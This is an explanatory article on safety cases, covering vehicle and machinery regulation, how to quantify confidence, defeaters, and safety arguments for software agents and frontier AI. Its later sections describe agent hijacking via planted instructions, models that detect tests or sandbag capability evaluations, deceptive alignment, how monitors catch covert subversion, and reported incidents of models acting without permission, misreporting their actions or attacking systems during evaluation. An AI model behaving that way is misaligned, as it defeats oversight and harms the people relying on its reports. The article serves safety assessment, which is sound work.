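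The European Union already has its own approval rules for automated driving, published in EUR-Lex, its legal database. They require a safety management system and reports on vehicles in use. They also set criteria for judging whether the manufacturer's safety concept covers the relevant traffic scenarios, hazards and risks, and whether simulation results are valid.

### Factory machines and the AI Act

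The warehouse robot would fall under different European laws, including the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. According to Wolny and colleagues, the regulation requires certain safety components that continue to learn in service to be assessed by a notified body, an organization authorized by a government to assess products. A person detector with fixed weights is not in this group, but it may still need outside assessment if no harmonized European standard covers it.

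The AI Act classes an AI system in a product as high-risk if it is a safety component and the law covering that product requires third-party assessment. The robot's detector could therefore stop being classed as high-risk, without being changed, once a suitable standard removes the need for that assessment. High-risk systems must meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

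The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the AI Act's detailed requirements to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own safety laws. Notified bodies may therefore have to assess learned safety components without those requirements in effect for more than 18 months after the Machinery Regulation starts to apply.

Wolny and colleagues find no structured argument that meeting the requirements of the two laws makes a machine safe. They suggest using a safety case to connect general legal duties with detailed technical measures. This would be new for most manufacturers, because safety cases are rare in the machinery industry and its main safety standards do not cover them. They also find no detailed example of a safety case for machinery with AI, so notified bodies have little to compare a first attempt with.

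### How much a favourable review is worth

An assessor's approval adds much confidence in a safety case only if the assessor would probably have rejected an unsound one. Suppose that 80% of safety cases are sound and that an assessor approves 95% of those. If the assessor also approves 20% of the unsound cases, an approved case has a 95% chance of being sound. If the assessor approves 80% of the unsound cases, the chance is only 83%, barely higher than the 80% before the assessment.

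How often assessors find faults depends partly on their access, because they can't find a fault in evidence that the company withholds. British officials are considering whether to let suppliers get a driving system approved separately from the vehicle. They think this could avoid repeated assessments, but they also see a risk that companies will withhold information from each other and that legal responsibility will become unclear. The vehicle's assessor might then know that the driving system was approved without seeing the reasons for the approval.

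Even full access may not be enough to assess end-to-end systems, in which one AI model does the whole driving task. Japan has asked the UN working group to consider special requirements for them, because their decisions are hard to follow and reproduce. If a car brakes too late, an assessor can't tell a detection error from a planning error as easily as in a system with separate components. The safety case then has to rely more on tests of the whole vehicle, and the assessor needs to know enough statistics to judge whether enough tests were done.

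Outsiders have difficulty checking an assessor's competence. The draft UN guidance mentions a standard for testing laboratories that covers competence and impartiality, but does not require accreditation under it. The announcements about Aurora and Waymo do not give the number of cases the reviewers have rejected. Companies that commission reviews also have little reason to publicize a bad result, so a series of favourable announcements is weaker evidence than it seems. Regulators could measure the assessor's competence by planting known faults in a copy of a safety case, such as a missing hazard or test results from an old software version, and counting how many the assessor finds.

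## How much confidence the combined evidence justifies

A favourable review, a test result, a proof or a year of service without accidents each removes only some of the doubt about a safety case. Whoever decides whether a system may operate has to judge how much doubt remains after all the evidence is taken together. That depends on how the claims fit together and on whether one mistake could undermine several of them.

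### When every claim has to be true

Most safety cases split the top claim into parts that must all be true. Suppose a case has ten such claims and the reviewers are 95% confident in each. If the claims are independent, the chance that all ten are true is:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

If one of the ten supporting claims were false, the top claim could still be true, but the safety case would no longer show that the top claim was true. To be 95% confident in the whole argument, the reviewers need about 99.5% confidence in each of the ten claims. With a hundred claims, they need about 99.95% confidence in each.

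The chance that every claim in a safety case is true depends on how the claims are related. If a safety case has ten claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, and they can only be false together, for example because the wrong software version was tested, the chance that all ten are true is 95%. If no two of them can be false at the same time, the chance is 50%.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies this kind of calculation to part of a safety case about people misusing an advanced AI model for cyberattacks. The researchers conjecture that reaching high enough confidence in the lowest-level claims would be "very challenging", especially for claims about the future. They also suggest that supporting the same claim with several different arguments might improve the result.

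### When two arguments support the same claim

A multi-legged argument supports the same claim with two or more separate lines of evidence. The safety case for Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station used one for the software that shuts down the reactor. One leg concerned the quality of the development process, and the other concerned analysis and testing of the finished software.

Suppose that each of two legs leaves 10% doubt about a claim:

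| Relationship between the doubts | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|
| Independent | 10% × 10% = 1% |
| Half of the mistakes that defeat one leg also defeat the other | 10% × 50% = 5% |
| Every mistake that defeats one leg also defeats the other | 10% |

Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, call two legs of an argument independent if each gives 90% confidence and together they give 99%. They consider this unlikely in practice, because a false assumption in one leg suggests that the engineers do not understand the system well, which casts doubt on the other leg too. For a driverless train, the training data, test scenes and simulations all depend on the same operational design domain (ODD), so one omission from the ODD can weaken all three.

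Bloomfield and Littlewood also separate doubt about the evidence from doubt about the assumptions behind it. Let α be the chance that the claim is false even though the assumptions are true and the evidence is favourable, and let *p* be the chance that the assumptions are false. If we pessimistically treat the claim as false whenever the assumptions are, then:

doubt ≤ α(1 − p) + p

For example, if a detector completes 299 encounters with people without a miss, the statistical doubt (α) about the claim that it misses at most 1% of people is 5%. If there is also a 10% chance that the encounters were unrepresentative, the total doubt is up to 14.5%. Thousands more encounters of the same kind would reduce α almost to zero, but the total doubt would stay above 10%.

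A second leg can reduce this remaining doubt. If we assume that two valid legs are no more convincing than one, *p* gives way to *r*, the chance that the assumptions of both legs are false. With α and *p* both at 10%, the results are:

| Argument | Chance that all the assumptions fail | Maximum doubt |
|---|---|---|
| One leg | 10% | 19% |
| Two legs that always fail together | 10% | 19% |
| Two legs that sometimes fail together | 5% | 14.5% |
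| Two legs that fail independently | 1% | 10.9% |

The remaining doubt depends heavily on the starting assumptions. If we instead treat the claim as certain whenever both legs are valid, independent legs leave only 2.8% doubt.

Combining two different kinds of argument for a safety claim can justify more confidence than combining two similar ones. When Bloomfield and Littlewood combine tests with a mathematical proof, the doubt about the claim falls to 1.9%, provided that the assumptions behind the two are independent. If the assumptions always fail together, the doubt is 10%, the same as for the proof alone. The calculation also requires a proof of the claim itself, and nobody can yet prove that a neural network will recognize people in camera images.

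### Good news that lowers confidence

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, studied how testing and proof combine using a Bayesian network, a diagram of events and the probabilities that connect them. In one example, testing and proof each left 12% doubt alone, and using both reduced it to 4.5%. Multiplying the two doubts, as if they were independent, would have given 1.4%.

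In another example, the second leg made things worse. The claim was that the software fails on at most one demand in a thousand:

| Evidence | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 80.0% |
| Successful proof | 96.6% |
| 10,006 tests without a failure | 99.96% |
| Both | 96.7% |

The imaginary expert in this example thought the software had about a 1% chance of being perfect, so a proof would almost certainly fail if the specification was correct. Under the model's pessimistic assumption, a proof would always succeed if the specification was wrong. A successful proof was therefore evidence of a wrong specification, and it raised the expert's doubt about the specification from 0.04% to 3.7%.

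Littlewood and Wright do not claim that real experts hold such beliefs, but a similar problem could easily arise with a learned component. If a detector agreed with every label in a large test set, including labels for barely visible people, its developers should ask whether a similar network produced the labels or whether the test images were in the training data.

### Attacking one claim

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. Suppose a safety case claims that a train's detector misses at most 1% of people on the track within its ODD. The evidence is 299 encounters without a miss, and the argument is that these encounters are independent and representative. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three kinds of defeater, which could look like this:

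| Kind | What it attacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | In a later trial, the detector missed 6 of 120 people. |
| Undermining | The evidence | The testers counted detections that came too late for the train to stop. |
| Undercutting | The step from evidence to claim | The ODD includes snow, but no encounter took place in snow. |

The undercutting defeater is the easiest to overlook because every test result can be correct while the conclusion is still wrong.

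*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) explains how a team should deal with such an attack. As soon as a reviewer raises the doubt about snow, the step it attacks and every claim above that step count as unsupported. The team then investigates the doubt, which the paper calls a defeater. If the ODD includes snow and the test log confirms that there was none during testing, the defeater is sustained, and the team must change the safety case or the train.

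The team could collect 299 new encounters at random over a whole year. It could also remove snow from the ODD, but then it would need a claim that the train detects snow and responds safely. Or it could accept the doubt as a residual risk, if the risk is insignificant. That would be unreasonable if 5% of encounters happen in snow, because a detector that missed everybody in snow would miss at least 5% of people overall.

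If the defeater is wrong, the team can refute it with a defeater of its own. For example, the log might record only the forecast, while the images show that 15 of the encounters did take place in snow. A reviewer could reply that 15 encounters without a miss support only a claim that the detector misses at most 18% of people in snow. The team could answer that its claim concerns the average over the ODD. That answer is correct, but it might lead the reviewer to ask for a separate claim about snow. The team records the exchange so that later reviewers can see how it dealt with the doubt.

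Safety engineers have always asked themselves such questions, but according to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), they often don't write them down.

### Stricter arguments and negative arguments

The method in this example belongs to Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield and Rushby introduced in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), they judge a safety case by whether its logic is sound, how probable its claims are, whether it survives attempts to defeat it, and how serious the remaining doubts are. They aim for "indefeasible" confidence, which means the team has considered doubts so thoroughly that it is confident no further doubt would change the decision.

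Each step of the argument should be deductive, so that the parent claim must be true if the claims below it are. Any extra condition needed for this is stated as a side-claim. For instance, if a team splits a claim by hazard, the side-claim is that the team has identified all the hazards and considered them both individually and in combination.

For the method of Schnitzer and colleagues, the side-claim would be that the list of AI safety concerns is complete, but nobody claims that it is. An Assurance 2.0 case would have to treat possible omissions as an open defeater or justify accepting them as a residual doubt.

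Evidence supports a safety claim in two steps. The first establishes a measured result, such as "the detector reported the person in all 299 encounters". The second infers a useful claim from that result, such as "the detector misses at most 1% of people in the operational design domain". With learned components, most of the difficulty is in the second step.

Assurance 2.0 suits conventional software better than neural networks, and Bloomfield and Rushby deal with AI in separate papers. They write that justified confidence requires "near-complete understanding" of how a system works, which nobody has for a large neural network. Assurance 2.0 does not supply that understanding, but engineers can use it to show exactly where understanding is missing.

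In eliminative argumentation, the team lists the reasons why the top claim could be false, called defeaters, and tries to refute them all. Its advocates express confidence as a pair of numbers. As *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) explains, 9|10 means that the team has resolved nine of the ten defeaters it identified. The pair is not a probability. A team that thought of three easy defeaters and resolved them all would score 3|3, while a more careful team might score 48|50 and have a much better case.

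### The dispute over numbers

Bayesian methods give each claim a probability and use the relationships between claims to calculate a probability for the top claim. Dempster-Shafer methods also allow the assessor to leave some belief uncommitted. An assessor might assign 70% of their belief to "the test results are reliable" and 10% to "they are unreliable", and leave the other 20% uncommitted. This records ignorance more accurately than dividing the 20% between the two.

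If two sources each assign 90% belief to a claim and leave 10% undecided, Dempster's rule for combining evidence gives 99% belief in the claim, which is justified only if the sources are independent. The rule can also give strange results when experts disagree. Suppose one expert is 99% sure that fog caused a missed detection, and another is 99% sure that a software error did. If each assigns the remaining 1% to a broken camera, the rule gives 100% belief that a broken camera was the cause, because it is the only cause both experts consider possible.

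In 2017, NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway published a study of twelve proposals for quantifying confidence in safety arguments. Five used Bayesian networks, five used Dempster-Shafer theory or a similar theory, and two used other methods. The researchers altered the proposers' own examples and showed that every method could give implausible results. They recommended against relying on such methods to approve critical systems until somebody had validated them.

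Averaging confidence across hazards can hide one that is uncontrolled. If a team has 99% confidence for nine of ten hazards and has done nothing about the tenth, the average is still 89%. Multiplying the numbers would avoid this problem, but no formula can account for a hazard that is missing from the list.

Bloomfield and Rushby answer part of this objection by calculating probabilities only after checking that the argument is sound. The uncontrolled hazard would leave the top claim unsupported, so they would not calculate an average. They also argue, in work described in *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), that no single measurement can represent confidence. Littlewood and Wright defend Bayesian probability as the right way to represent uncertainty, but warn against "naive trust" in a network's numerical results. They found their surprising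 examples by analysing the formulas, and think a single calculation would not have revealed them.

Without a numerical estimate of confidence, nobody could tell how much testing was enough. A catastrophic failure of an airliner must be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours, and testing this directly would take about 115,000 years. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that engineers can avoid this with conservative Bayesian inference. If the way they designed and checked the software makes them 95% sure that it contains no critical faults, *n* hours without a failure justify expecting about 10*n* more failure-free hours. The first few aircraft then provide the experience needed to approve longer service, though engineers must still justify the initial 95%.

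A team can also use numbers to decide what to do next. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* proposes ranking unresolved defeaters so that the team investigates the most important ones first. A rough estimate is good enough for this because a mistake only changes the order of the work. Approving a driverless train because its confidence score is 96% would require much better evidence that the score is meaningful.

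### Where uncertainty about AI comes from

*The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan et al., 2026) describes three sources of uncertainty: the environment, the system's observation of it, and the system itself. All three can arise when a person is on the track in snow. The environment is uncertain because snow can take many forms. Snow on the lens may hide part of the person, and the neural network may respond badly to what remains visible because few of its training images show snow.

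Together, these three kinds of uncertainty produce a fourth, "assurance uncertainty", which is doubt about how far to trust the safety argument. It can be large even when the system works well. If nobody tested the detector in snow, it might still recognize everybody in those conditions, but the safety case would give no good reason to believe so.

*Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025) recommends causal models of the system and its environment. For example, a model might show that snow affects a detector by reducing contrast and by covering the lens. Engineers could then test each effect separately and check that the requirements cover both. The model could also reveal that two apparently different tests depend on the same cause.

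Burton and colleagues expect some uncertainty to remain because the environment and system are complex. They therefore want developers to repeat the analysis as they learn more and to be open about how strong each safety claim is. Thomas and Conrad likewise advise railway engineers to explicitly manage the uncertainty in a safety argument, because many of its claims are not simply right or wrong.

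### The Nimrod safety case

The best-known failure of a safety case concerned the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft and did not involve AI. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had recently prepared a safety case for the fleet. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 official review concluded that fuel had probably reached a very hot air duct and ignited. A careful safety case should have identified this danger.

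Haddon-Cave called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. When BAE Systems handed over its work, 40% of the hazards were still "open" and 30% were "unclassified". He also criticized the independent adviser, QinetiQ, for not checking the work properly.

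Under the rules of Assurance 2.0, the open hazards would have left the top claim unsupported. But the rules work only if people apply them honestly, and the ordinary process had already made the hazards visible to anyone who looked. Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases to be shorter and easier to understand, not abolished, and suggested the name "risk cases" to remind authors that their job was to look for danger.

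### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2011 that safety cases are inherently prone to bias, because people who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and to interpret unclear results favourably. She thinks engineers should instead try to show that the system is unsafe. This objection is particularly strong for learned components, because developers choose the metrics, thresholds and test conditions and can usually find a combination that makes the model look good.

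Bloomfield and colleagues accept that people who judge safety cases are prone to confirmation bias. They recommend that developers deliberately raise doubts (defeaters) and investigate them vigorously. This helps, but a team can still choose doubts that it knows how to answer, so assessors should raise some themselves. Bloomfield and colleagues compare the search for defeaters to hazard analysis, but leave methods for it to a separate document.

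Adding more reviewers does not necessarily prevent overconfidence. Bloomfield and Littlewood cite a study of how physicists measured constants such as the speed of light. For more than a century, physicists overestimated the accuracy of these measurements, even though groups around the world checked one another's work. Few safety cases receive nearly as much independent scrutiny.

### What studies show about safety cases

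No controlled study seems to have compared accident rates in similar projects with and without safety cases. Such a study would be difficult because serious accidents are rare and companies that write good safety cases probably do other things well too. The Nimrod crash shows that a bad safety case can fail to prevent an accident, but one crash cannot show how many accidents other safety cases have prevented.

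*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* reports interviews with 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases. Their most common methods were review by colleagues, looking for defeaters (reasons the argument might fail) and using checklists. They generally preferred qualitative methods and had doubts about numerical ones. At most two mentioned the Assurance 2.0 framework. The sample is small, but the results suggest that research on calculating confidence has had little influence on everyday practice.

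### Safety cases written by language models

A safety case for an air traffic control system can run to more than 500 pages and refer to about 400 other documents. Because safety cases take so much work, researchers have tried using large language models to write them.

In *Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems*, Sivakumar (2024) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to generate safety cases and compared them with three published ones. GPT-4's versions were moderately accurate and very similar in meaning to the originals. But similarity is a poor measure of safety. "The detector finds people at 50 metres" and "the detector finds people at 5 metres" are almost the same sentence, but a car with the second detector could kill somebody. GPT-4 can also invent facts and give different answers to the same question. It dates from 2023, so these results are weak evidence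 of what current models can do.

A more recent experiment gave the model access to real documents. Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues (2026), in *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation*, used a language model to search a company's files and write 70 assurance cases for a wildfire monitoring system. The cases concerned the EU's cybersecurity rules rather than safety. These were the main results:

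| What the researchers measured | Result | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces of evidence that referred to a source | 307 of 356 (86%) | Does not show that the source supports the claim |
| Different sources behind those references | 42 | The same source appears about seven times on average |
| Accuracy of a second model that checked whether statements supported each other | 88% | Tested on at most 30 pairs of statements |
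| How well the checker's highlighted words explained its decisions | 3.06 out of 5 | Rated by one person, who was responsible for the product |

The 307 references draw on only 42 sources, so an error in one source could affect several claims at once. The checker was tested on so few pairs that its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 97%. Even a perfect checker of this kind would test only whether the statements fit together, because Ikhwantri and colleagues did not try to verify the underlying evidence.

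Language models can also review safety cases. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) proposes a method for reviewing GSN cases automatically and reports that no earlier work had attempted this. According to Ikhwantri and colleagues, reviews by language models are often vague because the model has no access to the technical documents behind the case.

Finding defeaters may be a better use of language models. *CoDefeater* (2024) tested this in two case studies and found that a language model could suggest both defeaters people had already identified and plausible new ones. *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) also reported practical experience with the approach. Errors are less dangerous here because a mistaken doubt wastes some of an engineer's time, while a false claim can hide a hazard.

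The usual measures of success are still weak. *LLMs as Judges* lists informativeness, usefulness, coherence and reasonability among the criteria researchers have used. A model could score well on all four by listing sensible but minor objections while missing the one that matters. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) automates the judgement of quality itself. Planting known faults in a safety case would be a better test of a model, as it would be of a human assessor. The reviewing model should also be different from the one that wrote the case, because a model that overlooked a hazard when writing may overlook it again when reviewing.

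## Safety arguments for software agents

The safety case for a software agent has to cover the actions the agent can take before anyone reviews them. A software agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can run code, spend money or alter records. When a language model drafts a safety case, by contrast, people can check the text before they rely on it.

Take an invented agent that handles refunds for an online shop. It reads customers' emails, looks up their orders, pays refunds and corrects the records. Most parts of a vehicle's safety case have a counterpart here, but none of the matches is exact:

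| Vehicle | Refund agent | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain (ODD) | Authorized scope: refunds of up to €100, to the card that paid, for orders from the past 60 days | Some tasks are too open-ended for anyone to list the actions they need. |
| Hazard analysis | Analysis of harmful actions, such as paying the wrong person or deleting a record | Some inputs come from people who want to cause the harm. |
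| Safe stop | Halting the agent or rolling back its changes | Some actions cannot be undone. |
| Evidence about one software release | Evidence about one model with one set of instructions and tools | Any of these can change within weeks. |
| Tests in simulation and on roads | Trials on copies of real requests | The model may behave differently if it recognizes a test. |

### Scope and harmful actions

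An ODD describes the surroundings, while an authorized scope describes what the agent itself may use and do. This gives the shop an advantage over a carmaker, which cannot prevent fog. The shop's payment server can reject every refund above €100, whatever the model outputs, and engineers can verify that server by conventional methods.

However, 500 refunds of €90 to people who never returned anything would all be within the scope. The shop therefore also needs something like an ODD, such as a list of the languages and kinds of complaint it has tested the agent on.

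An agent's scope is hard to set when its task is open-ended. An agent that has to "close last week's complaints" might need to contact a courier, search a second database or write a short program. Permissions broad enough to allow such unforeseen steps also allow unforeseen harm. Some models also try to exceed their limits. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model went ahead with tasks without asking permission.

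Engineers can analyse hazards by starting from the losses that matter (money, customers' data, correct records) and working back to the actions that could cause them. This is more practical than taking each tool and asking how its use might cause harm, because 20 tools allow 3.2 million sequences of five actions, even before counting what the agent writes in each. Lee and colleagues add that prompts, retrieved documents, tool interfaces and users' working habits all shape a model's behaviour, so engineers have to analyse the agent together with its surroundings.

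### Attackers and recognizable tests

Random trials are poor evidence that an agent can withstand an attacker. Suppose that one email in 100,000 contains wording that makes the agent pay a refund it shouldn't. A test on 299 random emails has only a 0.3% chance of including one, but a fraudster who discovers the wording can put it in every email.

Judging weaknesses one at a time can also miss attacks that combine them. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), a US government team at first thought two flaws in ChatGPT Agent were useless to attackers. The team then combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads, and the combined attack worked about half the time.

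Tests differ from actual use even when there is no attacker. In July 2026, OpenAI described a model built to work alone for long periods. During limited internal use, the model showed unwanted behaviour that the company's evaluations had missed. OpenAI concluded that test conditions "will never perfectly match those they encounter in actual use". This is another example of the reality gap, which more realistic trials can narrow.

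An agent that can tell when it is being tested is harder to assess, because its results depend on whether it notices the test. Suppose an agent recognizes 90% of trials as tests and behaves perfectly in those, but takes a harmful action in 5% of the rest. It has a 22% chance of passing 299 trials without a failure. If it passed, the zero-failure formula would support a claim that it causes harm in at most one task in 100, but in service, where it recognizes that no task is a test, it would cause harm in one task in 20.

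### Halting and undoing

Like a train, a software agent takes time to stop safely. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that OpenAI can stop a research model's further output within 35 seconds of a stop command. In that time, an agent that paid two refunds a second could pay up to 70 more. OpenAI built the control into the infrastructure that runs its models, so research projects do not each need their own off switch.

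Someone also has to decide to give the command. Under rules that OpenAI described in August 2026, its teams should pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a warning is false, and in that time the same agent would pay 3,600 refunds.

Rollback, which restores an earlier state, works well for a database with a recent backup, less well for a refund that the customer has already spent, and not at all for a confidential file that the agent has emailed to a stranger. Halting can also do damage, such as when the agent has deleted records from one system but not yet written them to the next. Actions that nobody can undo therefore need safeguards that apply beforehand. The shop could require a person to approve each refund, though a busy person may approve everything, or it could hold each refund for a day. A delay is often the better choice because the action can still be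 cancelled before it takes effect.

### Three arguments that a model will not cause serious harm

Companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier AI, worry about severe harms, such as an agent breaking into computer networks. The usual starting point for safety arguments about such harms is *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (2024) by Joshua Clymer, Nick Gabrieli, David Krueger and Thomas Larsen. It distinguishes arguments that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would prevent one, and that the model can be trusted not to cause one even though it could. A fourth kind of argument, for much more powerful systems, relies on the judgement of trustworthy AI advisers.

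An inability argument has four premises:

1. Causing the harm requires a particular capability, such as finding unknown flaws in software.
2. The developer's tests would reveal the capability if the model had it.
3. The model failed the tests.
4. Nothing added later, such as better tools or further training, will supply what is missing.

Premise 3 is easy to establish. Premise 2 is harder, because a model may fail a test because the prompt was poor, or fail on purpose. Premise 4 is a prediction about what other people will do with the model.

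An inability argument also works only until a model becomes capable of causing the harm. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before the release of a model with "High" capability in an area such as cybersecurity, so in effect an inability argument is enough below that level. In August 2026, OpenAI decided that its model Astra might have reached the still higher "Critical" level in cybersecurity, so it could no longer use the argument for Astra. The argument never covered ordinary harms such as paying the wrong refund, because any agent that can pay refunds can make that mistake.

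In a safeguards argument, the developer accepts that the model could cause harm. The developer must show that it has found every route to the harm, that some safeguard blocks each route in time, and that the safeguards hold against the best efforts of the model or an attacker. If the developer relies on several layers, it must also show that they have no common cause of failure, as two cameras do when fog blinds both. The agent itself can be a common cause, because a model that finds a flaw in the software that isolates it might use the same skill on the software that monitors it.

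The third argument concerns a model's dispositions, meaning how it tends to behave when it has a choice. A real attempt at one began in November 2026, when OpenAI let the research organization Apollo Research examine whether its models could covertly work against their developers. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the four claims that Apollo will assess:

1. Training did not give the models an incentive for subversion.
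2. Strong evaluations and deliberate attempts to provoke subversion do not bring it out.
3. The models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Claim 3 provides little assurance without claim 4. If the monitors catch half of all attempts, a model that has made three still has a 12.5% chance of a clean record. Claim 4 depends on whether the reasoning a model writes down reflects what it goes on to do. The list also needs the premise that dispositions seen in today's tasks will persist in new tasks and in the next version of the model. Dispositions can change between versions. For example, GPT-6.1 Astra's maker found it less honest about its own actions than GPT-6 Astra, which had come out less than a month before.

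Even if all these premises hold, the conclusion covers only deliberate subversion. A well-meaning agent can still misread an order number.

### The CSIRO templates

Lee and colleagues, most of whom work at Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, wanted safety cases for AI to have reusable parts. They reviewed 112 studies and sorted what they found into three types of claim, five types of argument and seven families of evidence:

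| Element | Types |
|---|---|
| Claim | Assertion-based, constraint-based, capability-based |
| Argument | Demonstrative, comparative, causal or explanatory, risk-based, normative |
| Evidence | Empirical, mechanistic, comparative, expert-driven, formal methods, operational data, model-based |

For the refund agent, "it never pays more than €100" is a claim about a constraint, and "it cannot obtain a password" is a claim about a capability. Lee and colleagues intend these types as ways of looking at an argument and do not expect every claim to fit just one.

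A template sets out how chosen elements fit together, and a pattern combines templates to address a recurring problem. The four patterns cover capabilities that developers discover only by testing, comparisons with no agreed right answer, systems that keep changing, and decisions based on thresholds. Lee and colleagues try their approach on an AI system that evaluates tenders for a government.

They want claims to be conditional, with the context, the limits on the system and the assumed capabilities written into them. They also want quality criteria for the evidence and triggers for revising it. Here are those parts filled in for the refund agent, with invented figures:

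| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Under the conditions below, the agent's share of wrong decisions is at most half a percentage point above that of the shop's staff. |
| Context | Requests in English about orders from the past 60 days |
| Limits on the system | The payment server rejects refunds above €100 or to a different card. |
| Assumed capability | The agent cannot obtain a staff member's password. |
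| Type of argument | Comparative |
| Evidence | The agent decided 12 of 1,000 requests wrongly, and staff decided 20 of another 1,000 wrongly. |
| Quality criterion | Three reviewers judge each decision without knowing who made it. |
| Triggers for revision | A new model version, instruction, tool or refund policy |

The figures support the claim. Allowing for chance, the agent's true error rate is unlikely to be more than about 0.1 percentage points above the staff's. The figures do not show that the agent is better than the staff, because the difference between 12 and 20 errors could easily be due to chance.

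Comparing an agent with a human or automated baseline suits tasks in which experts disagree about the right answer, but Lee and colleagues point out that many of these baselines were never formally certified. If a shop's staff are careless, an equally careless agent could pass the comparison. An agent can also do more harm than the staff at the same error rate. A clerk who misreads the refund policy repeats the mistake until a colleague notices, whereas an agent could repeat it in every refund it pays that night. The shop would therefore also need to claim that the total loss is limited.

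The template helps with the assumed capability. Without it, an engineer in a hurry might never have mentioned passwords. A reviewer who sees the entry can ask for the evidence, which would itself be a small inability argument. The triggers are less dependable because they work only if the shop learns of each change to a model it rents from someone else.

Lee and colleagues also propose software for building safety cases, a validator for government bodies or accredited assessors, and a registry of approved cases. The registry would let a regulator see whether a dozen shops all rely on the same unsupported assumption about one supplier's model.

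### A criticism from safety engineers

The research behind these arguments comes largely from the alignment community, which studies how to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) find in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the community's work on safety cases has "significant limitations", even where it explicitly borrows from safety engineering. They want to rebuild this work on methods already used in safety-critical industries.

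The worked case by Feakins and colleagues combines the dangers of deceptive alignment and of model capabilities relevant to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A deceptively aligned model behaves well during training and testing because this helps it pursue a different goal later. Feakins and colleagues build the case from theoretical sketches that alignment researchers had already published.

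A deceptive model could undermine two safety arguments that look independent. It could defeat an inability argument by failing a CBRN test on purpose, and an argument from its dispositions by behaving perfectly whenever it detected signs of a test.

York's guidance for autonomous systems, SACE, suggests that safety engineers would instead start with the harm and the setting in which it could occur, and treat deception as one of several possible causes. For example, a model can't release a pathogen by itself. Somebody has to ask it for help, get past the provider's checks, obtain materials and carry out the work. Engineers can make a claim about each step, and some of those claims don't depend on whether the model is honest.

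Ibrahim Habli, one of the three authors, also led the work on the BIG Argument, which covers general-purpose models. Its layers suit agents well. In the refund example, the supplier would make the safety argument for the model, and the shop would make it for the whole system, including the payment server and the staff. An ethical argument would address who is harmed by the agent's mistakes, for example whether it wrongly refuses refunds mainly to people who write poor English.

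Work on frontier AI can easily overlook the middle layer. For example, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) covers the companies that develop the models but not those that build products on them. The shop can complete its layer only if the supplier shares enough of its evidence, and using the BIG Argument does not oblige the supplier to do so.

Developers have a good answer to part of this criticism. In 2024, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described its own attempts as sketches of an argument's structure and said that a full case could run to hundreds of pages. More importantly, the established methods depend on knowledge that developers of frontier AI lack. An engineer can list the ways a valve fails and test each one, but nobody has such a list for a model whose capabilities its developers discover after training it. Insisting on the nuclear industry's methods could leave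 developers with no written argument at all, whereas a rough argument at least gives critics a premise to challenge.

This answer explains why the arguments are incomplete, but it does not justify approving a model based on them. If the premise that tests would reveal a dangerous capability lacks good support, so does the top claim, however understandable the reason. Some of the older industries' methods also do not require a complete theory of the model. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches and then resigned, wants AI companies to copy the redundant systems that nuclear plants and airports use to guard against human error, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*.

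### OpenAI's proposal of September 2026

Most of these arguments were written for an agent's release, but an agent can also do harm while it is still in training, as when OpenAI's agents attacked another company's systems during an evaluation in July 2026. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was already preparing explicit safety cases before certain rounds of reinforcement learning that it expected to make a model much more capable (his post is reported in Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’*).

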